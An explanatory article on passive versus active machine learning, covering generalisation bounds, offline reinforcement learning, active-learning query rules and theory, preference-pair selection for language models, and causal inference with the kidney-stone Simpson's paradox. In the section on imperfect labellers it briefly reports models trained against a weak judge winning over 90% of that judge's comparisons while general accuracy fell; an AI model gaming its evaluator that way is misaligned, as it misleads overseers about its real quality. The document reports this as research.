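# Passive and active machine learning: fixed datasets, interaction, offline reinforcement learning and causal methods

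## Who chooses the data and what the model is for

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Usually the data already exist when the learning starts, as when an algorithm fits a model to a hospital's records or a website's logs. This is called passive learning because the learner did not influence how the data were collected. In learning by interaction, the learner's choices determine the data it receives next, as when a program plays thousands of games and learns from the moves it tried.

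People were using records for purposes their collectors did not have in mind long before computers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with Caspar Neumann, a pastor in 17th-century Breslau who recorded births and deaths. He wanted to refute a superstition that certain ages (63 on one account, 49 or 81 on others) were especially dangerous. His figures reached the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 turned them into a life table and derived from it a formula for pricing life annuities. The English crown was then selling annuities at fourteen times the yearly payout whatever the buyer's age, which undercharged the young and overcharged the old. Halley's formula was sound so long as English buyers died at roughly the same rates as people in Breslau, and Neumann's records alone could not show whether they did.

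A model's intended use consists of the situations in which people will use it and the goal it should serve there. Halley's intended use went modestly beyond his data, and many modern uses go much further.

### The supervised guarantee

In supervised learning the learner receives m examples, each of which pairs an input x (a photograph, a set of test results) with the right answer y, the label. It searches a set H of candidate rules for one that predicts y from x. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The quantity of interest is the risk R(h), the average loss of a rule h over all the cases that could turn up. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all the cases. The standard remedy, which Franc (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization*, sets out for students, is to put the average loss on the sample in its place:

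R̂(h) = (1/m) · [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

The learner returns the rule with the lowest R̂. A rule could of course score well by memorising the sample, and Bloch and Davenport (2024), in their lecture notes, distinguish this from generalising, which means predicting the labels of unseen examples accurately. The guarantee is about generalising. In its simplest form, with finitely many candidate rules and a loss between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that every rule in H satisfies

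R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (ln 2|H| + ln 1/δ) / 2m ]

With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.023, so a rule that errs on 5% of the sample errs, with 95% confidence, on at most about 7.3% of new cases. With only 1,000 examples, the margin grows to 0.073. Increasing the number of candidates to a million, with the original 10,000 examples, raises the margin from 0.023 to only 0.030, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. The bound has to cover all the rules at once because the learner picks its rule after seeing the data.

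For large neural networks, counting candidate rules gives margins too wide to be useful. Hardt and Recht report that researchers have worked on the theory of generalisation for decades. Practitioners avoid the problem by using a test set that they keep out of training. The formula then applies to a single rule, so 10,000 test examples give a margin of about 0.014 however large the model is.

The lecture slides *Empirical risk minimization* define learnability so that the guarantee must hold for any distribution of inputs and labels. The definition does require that the examples be independent of one another and that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. The second condition was there from the start. Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early image classifier, in 1957, and the theorem that followed covered unseen images only if they came from the same distribution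 as the earlier ones. Hardt and Recht describe generalisation in this sense as a classifier doing "more of the same".

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is used on. When one occurs, the bound no longer applies. The model may still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Hardt and Recht warn that even small natural variations in how data arise can seriously degrade the performance of current predictive models.

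Anyscale's *Offline reinforcement learning* (2022), the slides of a talk, lists two assumptions besides independence: a model's outputs do not influence its future inputs, and the correct answers are available during training. A traffic forecast can violate the first of these, because drivers who see it change their routes, which changes the traffic.

### From predictions to decisions

At an addiction clinic, a clinician might note a patient's condition at the first visit and start a treatment, such as behavioural therapy. At later visits, the clinician notes the response and decides whether to continue, switch to medication or combine the two. After a year, the clinic counts the days of abstinence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a two-stage problem of this sort as a running example.

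Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions so as to collect the most reward over time, supplies the vocabulary. The patient's condition at a visit is the state and the treatment is the action. A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The reward is the score received at a step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

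return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the score is the number of sober weeks between monthly visits, and a patient manages 1, then 3, then 4. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 2.7 + 3.24 = 6.94. The horizon, the number of consecutive decisions whose consequences must be considered, is three. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The policy followed by the clinicians who produced the records, possibly unwritten, is the behaviour policy.

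The state has to contain whatever matters for the choice. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which conditions and treatments are coded as 0 or 1, and the second treatment works only if it is the opposite of the patient's initial condition. A policy based only on the current condition succeeds half the time, while one that uses the initial condition always succeeds.

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, write the probability of a whole course of states and actions as a product:

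p = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting state, T gives the probability of each next state, and π is the policy. The formula explains much of why decisions are harder than predictions. Because π is one of the factors, a clinic that changes its treatment rule causes a shift in the distribution of states, even if the patients and drugs stay the same. The clinic's records also have no label for the best treatment. They show the treatment each patient received and its outcome, but not what the other treatment would have done.

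### Two questions, four kinds of method

Who chose the data is one question, and whether the output is a prediction or a decision is another. The answers vary independently.

| | Output: a prediction | Output: a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Given data** | Ordinary supervised learning | Behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning, observational causal inference |
| **Chosen data** | Active learning | Experiments, bandits, online reinforcement learning |

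The clinic could use its existing records to forecast which patients will relapse under present practice, which is ordinary supervised learning. It could ask a specialist to review and label the charts a model would learn most from, which is active learning. It could also use the existing records to decide on treatments. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the actions the clinicians recorded, observational causal inference estimates a treatment's effect on a patient without running a trial, and offline reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest return without any new interaction. Or the clinic could run a randomised trial. A bandit algorithm would move patients towards the better treatment during the trial, and online reinforcement learning would do something similar for sequences of treatments.

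Offline reinforcement learning causes the most confusion because the learner receives its data passively but aims to act. Levine and colleagues keep the usual objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize expected return when the policy is deployed, but do not let the learner collect new data. Medicine is one of their reasons for this setup, since a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, but records of past treatment already exist. Anyscale's slides make the same distinction by separating two meanings of "reinforcement learning", a framework for making decisions and a family of algorithms that collect data as they go. According to the slides, almost every practical problem fits the framework, but collecting the data is rarely easy.

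Offline reinforcement learning resembles supervised learning, but it aims to act differently from the recorded behaviour, and preferably better, rather than to do well on more data of the same kind. It therefore has to estimate the results of actions that the record may not contain.

One benefit of letting a learner choose its own actions is that it needs fewer causal assumptions, as a classification by Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In the simplest setting, with one choice and one reward, such a learner can estimate each option's average reward by trying it, without assuming anything about the causal structure. A learner that only observes must either assume that no hidden variable influences both the action and the reward, or be given a causal diagram good enough to correct for such variables.

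In practice, the rows of the table overlap. Many algorithms learn from all their stored experience while adding to it, and a policy first trained offline can continue to learn online. These algorithms are "off-policy", meaning they can learn from data that another policy produced. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" only for learning from a dataset that never grows. It avoids "batch", which some authors use for the same thing and others use for methods that collect a fresh batch every round.

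"Passive" and "active" mean different things in different fields. In the active-learning literature, an active learner picks which examples will get labels. In reinforcement learning, "active" generally means collecting data online, and this is sometimes called "active learning" even though no labels are involved. The causal literature distinguishes watching a system from intervening in it, so a program that selects patient charts for a specialist to label is still passive, because it changes nothing about the patients. *Unsupervised Learning for RL* (Srinivas and Abbeel, 2021) reproduces another scheme, from the researcher Alex Graves, which classifies learning by whether it is active or passive and whether there is a teacher. Reinforcement learning counts as active, with the reward as the teacher, and training language models such as GPT-3 on raw text counts as passive without a teacher.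 The scheme has no obvious place for offline reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to miss the intended use

Coverage, or overlap, is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. It can be poor because the clinic's records come from city patients while the new model serves a rural district, or because the new policy calls for a sequence of treatments that no clinician ever tried. Where coverage is missing, the algorithm can only extrapolate, and more data help only if they include the missing situations or actions.

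The objective can also be wrong. Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who has a perfect estimate of the hours each applicant will work over the next five years and hires everyone above a threshold. This rule still penalises people who are likely to take the parental leave that the company offers. They also discuss a real case, a score called COMPAS that many American jurisdictions use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Measures of reoffending depend on where the police look for crime, and more records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without removing that distortion.

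The third failure is to mistake a correlation for an effect. If clinicians give the stronger drug to the sickest patients, those who receive it will do worse on average. A model can predict this correctly, but its prediction is not a reason to withdraw the drug. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action taken and the outcome. Causal notation separates P(y | x), the chance of y among cases where x happened to occur, from P(y | do(x)), the chance of y if someone sets x from outside.

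Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which observed and interventional probabilities lead to opposite rules. It has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The best rule is to pick the action that matches the state, which earns a return of 8.2. When they solve the decision problem with the observed probabilities instead of the interventional ones, every action in both states has a value of 9, and the rule they obtain is to pick the action that does not match. Their figures for the true values imply an average reward of 0.82 per step for matching and 0.18 for not matching, so the second rule earns a return of only 1.8. More records of the same kind would not correct the error, because the calculation already uses the exact observed distribution.

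### Levine's argument about unlabelled data

The choice of objective matters more when nobody has labelled the data, and there are strong incentives to use such data. Srinivas and Abbeel calculate that the labels in ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, hold about 12.8 million bits of information, while the pixels hold about 2,000 billion. They add that some bits are more useful than others. A network that learns to compress and reconstruct images may leave out a ping-pong ball, because so small an object hardly affects the reconstruction error, and a robot that relies on the network to hit the ball will then fail.

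In *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine (2021) observes that in recent years large models trained on large, varied datasets have tended to beat systems built on hand-made rules. Human labelling limits how large these datasets can get, so researchers have turned to unlabelled data. But people also design the usual objectives for such data, like predicting the next word or recognising that two altered copies come from the same image, and these objectives help only so far as they happen to correlate with later tasks. In all of these later tasks, Levine argues, AI systems are useful because people or machines base decisions on their outputs, and those decisions change something in the world. He concludes that a general training objective should favour learning whatever is most useful for bringing about outcomes.

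Reinforcement learning addresses this, but someone has to write a reward function by hand, and the standard algorithms collect their data online. To avoid hand-written rewards, Levine suggests training a policy π(a | s, g) that takes a goal g as an extra input and learns to get to any reachable state. To avoid online data collection, he suggests offline reinforcement learning. For example, a household robot that spends all its working time on its owner's chores could use its stored experience to learn how to reach quite different outcomes.

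The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. Its premise, that useful systems inform decisions, is hard to dispute. The argument from that premise to the training objective is weaker, since a model that predicts well enough might support many decisions without having trained on any. Levine accepts that word prediction and similar objectives work "up to a point", and that learning to predict how the world responds to actions is probably a good use of varied data too, but he claims that goal-reaching ties the training more directly to long-run outcomes.

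Levine also acknowledges that some rewards do not correspond to reaching any single state (for example, keeping a patient stable for years at low cost), so a policy that can reach every goal may still be wrong for the task. The algorithms are unstable and sensitive to their settings. Practitioners can tune a supervised learner's settings on examples held back from training, but he knew of no equivalent for a policy that has not yet acted.

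## Choosing which examples to label

Suppose the addiction clinic already has 100,000 old patient charts, but only a specialist who reads the notes can tell which patients relapsed. The specialist's time is expensive. In active learning, the learner selects which charts the specialist should read.

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) describes the most common form of active learning as a loop. The learner starts with a small, randomly drawn labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. It trains a model on the labelled set, scores every example in the pool with a query rule, or acquisition function, and sends a batch of the highest-scoring examples to the labeller. It then adds the newly labelled examples to the labelled set, retrains the model and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out.

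In a streaming version, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request each label before seeing the next example. In another version, the learner generates its own examples. These can be hard for a human to label, because a generated medical chart may describe a patient who could not exist.

### Ten labels instead of three thousand

Suppose each chart has a severity score between 0 and 1, with patients spread evenly over that range, and patients relapse exactly when their score is above some unknown cut-off t. The learner wants to locate t to within ε = 0.001. If it labels charts at random, it needs at least one in the narrow strip of width ε just above t. The chance that n random charts all miss the strip is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this below δ, the learner needs about

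n ≈ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

labels, which is about 3,000 for δ = 0.05.

Binary search needs far fewer labels. The learner first asks about a patient with a score of 0.5. If that patient relapsed, the cut-off is lower, so the learner next asks about a score of 0.25. Otherwise it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can contain t, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1024. With a real pool, the learner can only ask about charts that exist, so it still needs some 3,000 of them, but after sorting them by score it needs labels for just 12. To locate t ten times more precisely, random labelling needs 30,000 labels, while binary search needs three or four more than before. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same example to introduce the subject.

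Binary search can still work when there is some randomness in the labels. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example with N possible positions, where each query returns a random label whose probability depends on the position. The learner queries the midpoint repeatedly until it has estimated the probability of a positive label there to within 1/16. If more than 9/16 of the answers are positive, it keeps the left half, and if fewer than 7/16 are positive, it keeps the right half. This takes on the order of log N · log log N labels, while a passive learner needs on the order of N, which is 1/ε² in this example. But repeating a query only helps if the errors are independent, and a specialist who misreads an ambiguous chart may well misread it the same way the next day.

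### Query rules

Real charts do not line up along one scale, so the learner needs a substitute for the midpoint. Uncertainty sampling uses the examples about which the current model is least sure. If p₁ and p₂ are the model's highest and second-highest class probabilities, the common measures are

- least confidence: 1 − p₁, highest first
- margin: p₁ − p₂, lowest first
- entropy: −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, highest first

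The least confidence, margin and entropy rules rank examples identically when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the model gives three possible outcomes the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one chart, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. The margin rule picks the first chart, where the top two probabilities are closer (0.01 apart against 0.10). The entropy rule picks the second (1.57 bits against 1.07), and so does least confidence.

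A second approach is to train a committee of models and request labels for the examples on which they disagree. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measure disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the committee that predicts one of the two possible answers. This measure is 0 when the committee is unanimous and 0.25 when it splits evenly. They build the committee by training the same network from different random starting points, or by running one network many times with random parts switched off.

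Expected information gain measures how much an answer would tell the learner about which model is right:

I = H(Y | D) − E[ H(Y | θ, D) ]

H is entropy, Y is the unknown label, D is the data so far and θ is one model. The first term is the uncertainty of the committee's average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of its members. Suppose every member gives chart A a 51% chance of relapse, while half the members give chart B 95% and the other half 5%. The average prediction is close to 50% for both, so uncertainty sampling hardly distinguishes them. But the information gain is zero for A, because all the members make the same prediction, and 0.71 bits for B, because the label will be strong evidence against half of them.

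In practice, learners query in batches, because retraining a large network after each label takes too long. The 500 most uncertain charts may all be uncertain for the same reason, so some rules add diversity. The core-set method repeatedly picks the example farthest from anything already chosen:

next x = the x in the pool with the largest min ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ over all chosen z

where φ(x) is the network's internal representation of x. BADGE, a popular hybrid, works out how the last layer of the network would change if the model's own best guess were the true label. Uncertain examples tend to produce large changes, and different kinds of example produce changes in different directions. BADGE picks a batch of changes that are large and spread out.

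### When choosing saves little

The exponential saving in the cut-off example is unusual. Suppose patients relapse only if their score falls in a single slot 0.002 wide, and the learner does not know which of the 500 slots it is. To get an error below 0.001, the learner has to find the slot. Each negative answer eliminates only one slot, so it may need hundreds of questions. In general the number is of order 1/ε, the same as for labelling examples at random. Once the learner finds a positive example, it can locate the edges with two binary searches, which need few labels. The same difficulty arises with any rare class, where the learner may use most of its labels finding the first few cases. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, therefore makes the number of labels depend on the distribution of inputs, the rule to be learned and the accuracy required.

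*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that, without noise and for a very broad family of rule sets, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs strictly fewer labels, whatever the true rule (trivial cases aside). This is consistent with the 1/ε bound because the saving is only guaranteed once the learner demands enough accuracy. Finding a slot of fixed width takes a limited number of labels, and any further accuracy comes from binary searches, which need few. The 1/ε bound applies when the slot can be as narrow as the target error ε.

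Much of the theory generalises binary search. The learner keeps track of the rules that are still plausible given the labels so far and asks only about examples on which some of them disagree. According to Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, most work on the noisy case follows the CAL algorithm, which draws each query at random from this region of disagreement. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains the benefit. If the region contains a tenth of all charts, the gap in error between two plausible rules is ten times larger inside it than over the whole pool. A random sample from the whole pool would use nine labels in ten on charts where all the plausible rules agree.

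How fast the region shrinks depends on the problem, and the disagreement coefficient θ measures this. Let h* be the best rule, and let the distance between two rules be the share of inputs on which they differ. Then θ is the smallest number such that, for every r > 0,

P( some rule within distance r of h* disagrees with h* on x ) ≤ θ · r

For cut-offs, the rules within distance r are those between t − r and t + r. They disagree with h* on a strip of width at most 2r, so θ is 2. In the slot problem, if h* labels everything negative, every slot narrower than r is within distance r, and together those slots cover the whole line. A random input therefore falls in the region of disagreement with probability 1 however small r is, so no finite θ is large enough. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) extend the definition to other loss functions and show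 that θ grows only as √d for linear rules with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions.

Noise sets a stricter limit. Let ν be the error of the best rule in H, and suppose the learner must find a rule with an error of at most ν + ε. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that for some distributions every active learner needs about ν²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this bound to the order of dν²/ε², where d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Passive learning on the same example needs about dν/ε². With d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, active learning needs 1,000 labels and passive learning needs 10,000. Halving ε quadruples both figures. Active learning still reduces the number of labels by a factor of ν, but a logarithmic number is no longer enough.

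In their proof, most charts in the pool are of one common type that always has the same label, and the rest are of d − 1 rare types whose labels are nearly coin flips. With the numbers above, the rare types make up 24% of the pool, and each has a relapse rate of either 58% or 42%. To tell which, the specialist has to read roughly a hundred charts of that type, whatever order the learner chooses. The active learner saves labels only by skipping the common type.

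For two decades, the general upper bounds also contained the disagreement coefficient or something like it, so they guaranteed a saving only for some problems. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes it from the leading term. That term is now the number of labels passive learning needs multiplied by a factor proportional to ν, and it is always smaller than the passive number. Active learning can therefore always help in principle, but the saving is modest when even the best rule is often wrong.

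Noise also interferes with the query rules, because the examples a model is most uncertain about are often those with the most random labels, and the learner may spend its labelling budget on them. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this "noise-seeking" behaviour. Its algorithm lets the classifier abstain when the two labels are almost equally likely, which restores an exponential saving in labels. The clinic would then have to decide those cases in some other way.

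### Queried data are a biased sample

The guarantee for supervised learning assumed that the examples come from the same distribution as new cases. Active learning breaks this assumption by design, which can lead to bad results. Suppose patients relapse if their score is between 0.3 and 0.5 or above 0.6, but the learner can only fit a single cut-off. The best cut-off is 0.3, which is wrong only about the patients between 0.5 and 0.6, an error of 10%. Binary search first labels a patient at 0.5, who did not relapse, and discards every cut-off below 0.5. It then closes in on 0.6, which has an error of 20%, and further labels only locate 0.6 more precisely. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that some early active-learning algorithms had this defect and might miss the best rule even with unlimited labels.

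Queried examples also make a misleading test set. In a set of 10,000 charts, a model might get 2% of the 9,000 easy ones wrong and 40% of the 1,000 borderline ones, for a true error rate of 5.8%. If the learner queries half the borderline charts and 5% of the easy ones, it collects 950 labels, and the model is wrong on about 209 of them, or 22%.

The usual correction is importance weighting, which weights each labelled example by the inverse of its chance of selection. Here each borderline error counts as 2 and each easy error as 20, so the estimate is (200 · 2 + 9 · 20) / 10,000 = 5.8%, the true figure. The same weights can also correct the training. In the algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues, the learner assigns each arriving example a probability p of being queried and, if it queries the example, stores it with weight 1/p. It then picks the rule with the lowest weighted loss. This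 converges to the best rule in H for any distribution, provided p never falls below some positive minimum.

The repair works only if the choice of charts is random. A learner that always takes the 500 most uncertain charts gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for their absence. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single example with a weight of 1,000 can swing the result. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set p according to how widely the losses of the surviving rules differ on the example, which limits the variance.

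They tested this on handwritten 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. The active learner did about as well as a supervised learner trained on all 2,000 labels, but used fewer than a third of them. A simpler version based on a committee of decision trees used between 40% and 82% of the labels on five other datasets. Compared with passive learning, its error was 3.1 percentage points lower on one dataset, 0.8 points higher on another, and within half a point on the rest. The passive learner in these tests always got every label, so the experiments do not show how well it would have done with an equally small random sample, which is the comparison that matters to someone with a fixed budget.

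Companies also use the same correction for measurement. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much of the content users see on a platform breaks its rules. The system uses a model's risk scores to help decide which views to sample, then reweights the sample to remove the bias this introduces.

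### Comparisons with random sampling

For modern networks, active learning is often only slightly better than random sampling. Werner and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on three datasets, adding 500 labels per round up to a budget of 10,000 to 30,000. They repeated each experiment 20 times and compared accuracy averaged over the rounds. On its own, active learning improved on random sampling by 1–4%. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and pretraining improved on it by up to 60%, with the labels still chosen at random. Active learning also requires training a new model every round, so it took 20 to 60 training runs, while the other methods need only one.

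Werner and colleagues used two kinds of pretraining. One starts from a network trained on ImageNet, so it brings in information from more than a million existing labels. The other, SimCLR, uses no labels, yet it still produced a larger gain than any active-learning method. When they added active learning to the best combination of augmentation and pretraining, the uncertainty-based rules still beat random sampling by a statistically significant margin, though the choice among the good rules made little difference. The core-set method did not consistently beat random sampling. They recommend using active learning last, to gain the final few percentage points.

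Gains this small are hard to measure reliably. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, cites a survey which found that the reported performance of random sampling varies by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. That is several times the effect Werner and colleagues measured, so a single run of random sampling is not an adequate baseline. The review also notes that query rules tend to match or underperform random selection when there are very few initial labels, batches are large, or the data distribution shifts.

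Whether active learning beats random sampling can also depend on the metric. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) applies active learning to the design of the channel that guides a car's window glass. The active learner needed 15,000 labels to reach an R² (the share of variance the model explains) of 0.96, while the random learner needed 30,000. With about 76,000 labels the active learner reached 0.984, which the random learner did not reach with up to 100,000. But its mean absolute error was 0.063, worse than the 0.050 of a model trained on 60,000 random labels. R² depends on squared errors, which give large errors more weight, so one plausible explanation is that the chosen examples reduced the few large errors but increased the many small ones. A model trained on all 886,215 labels had an R² of only 0.976, which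 suggests that some of these differences come from the training rather than the choice of data.

### Expert labels for language models

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system at Google that detects unsafe advertisements. A language model first labels a large set of ads as, say, clickbait or harmless. The system clusters the two groups separately and, where the clusters overlap, finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. It sends these pairs to experts, giving preference to those that cover more of the space of ads. The engineers fine-tune the model on some of the expert labels, use the rest for evaluation, and repeat the process.

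Their experiments compared models fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with models fine-tuned on 250 to 450 expert labels. Each model's score is Cohen's kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement between the model and the experts and pₑ is the rate expected by chance.

| Model size and task | Crowd labels | Chosen expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
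| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The number of labels fell by a factor of roughly 200 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. The larger model improved a great deal, and the smaller one did equally well with far fewer labels. But it is hard to say how much of this is due to active learning, because three things changed at once: the selection of examples, the labelers (experts replaced crowd workers, whose labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41), and the share of positive examples, which rose from about 5% to about 40%. Krause and Chang describe no test with a few hundred expert labels on randomly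 chosen ads, which would have separated the effect of selection from that of expert labeling. They also evaluated the models on ads that the same process had picked out as confusing, so the scores do not show how well the models do on ordinary ads.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Much of the feedback used to train language models consists of comparisons. A person or another model sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A learner can use the query rules above to choose which pairs to submit, where the unknown label is which response is better.

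Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active learning in online direct preference optimisation, in which the current model generates responses, a judge compares them, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Their active learner, described in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. They compared it with random pairs on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the same number of labels. The active learner had no consistent advantage in win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. Each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

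Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points on average, depending on the judge. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. They suggest that random pairs usually do well because a pretrained model's own responses are already varied and relevant. They tested only one active method, which differs from usual uncertainty sampling because its second step favours pairs on which the model already has the strongest preference.

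Other results are more favourable to active selection. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trains a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The experimenters took 256,000 actively selected examples and 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million, had the same annotator label both sets, and continued training the same model on each. The selected examples gave consistently better results on a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. This is a cleaner test than Google's because only the selection differs. It is also compatible with Oh and colleagues' result. In their experiment the model kept generating new candidates, whereas a fixed pool may contain many examples that the model can already handle, and skipping those saves labels.

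*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of choosing pairs of responses, with a large language model as the judge. Training on random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046. A rule called MaxMin, whose name suggests that it pairs the best response with the worst, raised it by 0.111. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses. MaxMin raised that score by 0.289, compared with 0.077 for random pairs. MaxMin did slightly worse than random pairs on grade-school mathematics and on following precise instructions, so the best rule depends on what the model is for.

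### Imperfect and expensive labellers

Most of the theory assumes one labeller who charges the same price for every answer. Real labellers make mistakes, differ in skill, and may refuse a question or take longer over a hard one. In a more realistic setting, the learner chooses both the example and who labels it, and tries to get the most from its budget.

Sometimes the best use of a labeling budget is to get another label for an example that already has one. If crowd workers are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. An expert who is right 95% of the time and costs as much as five crowd workers would then be the better buy. Active learning strengthens the case for experts because it selects the examples that are hardest to label. Krause and Chang report that, in their applications, expert labels reliably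 beat crowdsourced ones only when the experts agreed with each other at a kappa above about 0.8.

A model can also do the labelling. In the system for measuring policy violations, a language model labels the samples, and staff regularly check it against expert-labelled examples. This made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review, at comparable quality. When labels are this cheap, there is less to gain from choosing examples carefully. But a model's systematic errors recur across its labels, so repeating the question or labelling more examples does not remove them. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, models trained with a weak model as the judge could win more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

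### What the learner cannot ask

An active learner chooses which charts to have labeled, but only from the pool the clinic already has. It cannot request labels for kinds of patients missing from that pool, and finding out how a patient would have done on another drug would still take an experiment.

Shin and colleagues worked within these limits, using recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The learner picks pairs of short recorded segments, a person says which of the two is closer to what they want, and the learner fits a reward function to the answers. Offline reinforcement learning then finds a policy with a high return under that reward. In one test, the person wanted the robot to circle the maze counter-clockwise. No recording contained a full circuit, but the learner combined pieces of different recordings to form one, without moving the robot during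 training. Of the rules they tried for choosing pairs, the best was to pick those on which a committee of separately trained networks disagreed most.

They also found that many standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning are useless for testing such methods. On these benchmarks, policies trained with every recorded reward replaced by zero or a constant did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, so even a perfect choice of questions could have made little difference.

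## What observed data can and cannot say about cause and effect

The clinic can sometimes use its existing records to calculate how well its patients would do, on average, under a different treatment, without running an experiment. But the calculation also requires causal assumptions that the records do not contain.

### A reversal in the kidney-stone records

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone, or smaller than 2 mm, after three months. Treatment A, open surgery, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Treatment B, a keyhole operation through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper about advertising on the search engine Bing, reproduces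 the study's figures by stone size:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: open surgery** | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| **B: keyhole operation** | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones but worse overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. It arose because stone size was a confounder. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and the doctors mostly kept open surgery (A) for the hard cases, so three quarters of A's patients had large stones, against less than a quarter of B's.

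Most people trust the split figures over the totals. *Confounding*, a post on the website of the researcher Léon Bottou, traces this preference to the assumption that success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure, and that this dependence stays the same however doctors choose procedures. Under this assumption, if doctors chose by tossing a coin, a patient with large stones would still have the same chance of success with open surgery.

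### Structural causal models

A structural causal model writes such assumptions down as equations. There is one equation for each variable, and it computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. For the kidney stones, the equations are

size = f₁(noise₁)
treatment = f₂(size, noise₂)
outcome = f₃(size, treatment, noise₃)

with noise terms that are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph, which must not contain a loop. The functions themselves may be unknown. The Bing paper models ad placement with eight equations. Its engineers know six of the functions because they programmed them, but not the two that describe what users search for and what they click on.

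An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Under do(treatment = A), the second equation becomes "treatment = A", so stone size no longer influences the treatment but still influences the outcome. *Active & Passive Causal Inference Learning* (Im and Cho, 2023) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a cup of coffee. If a thermometer in the cup shows 70 degrees, the coffee is probably hot, but forcing the reading up to 70 does not heat the coffee.

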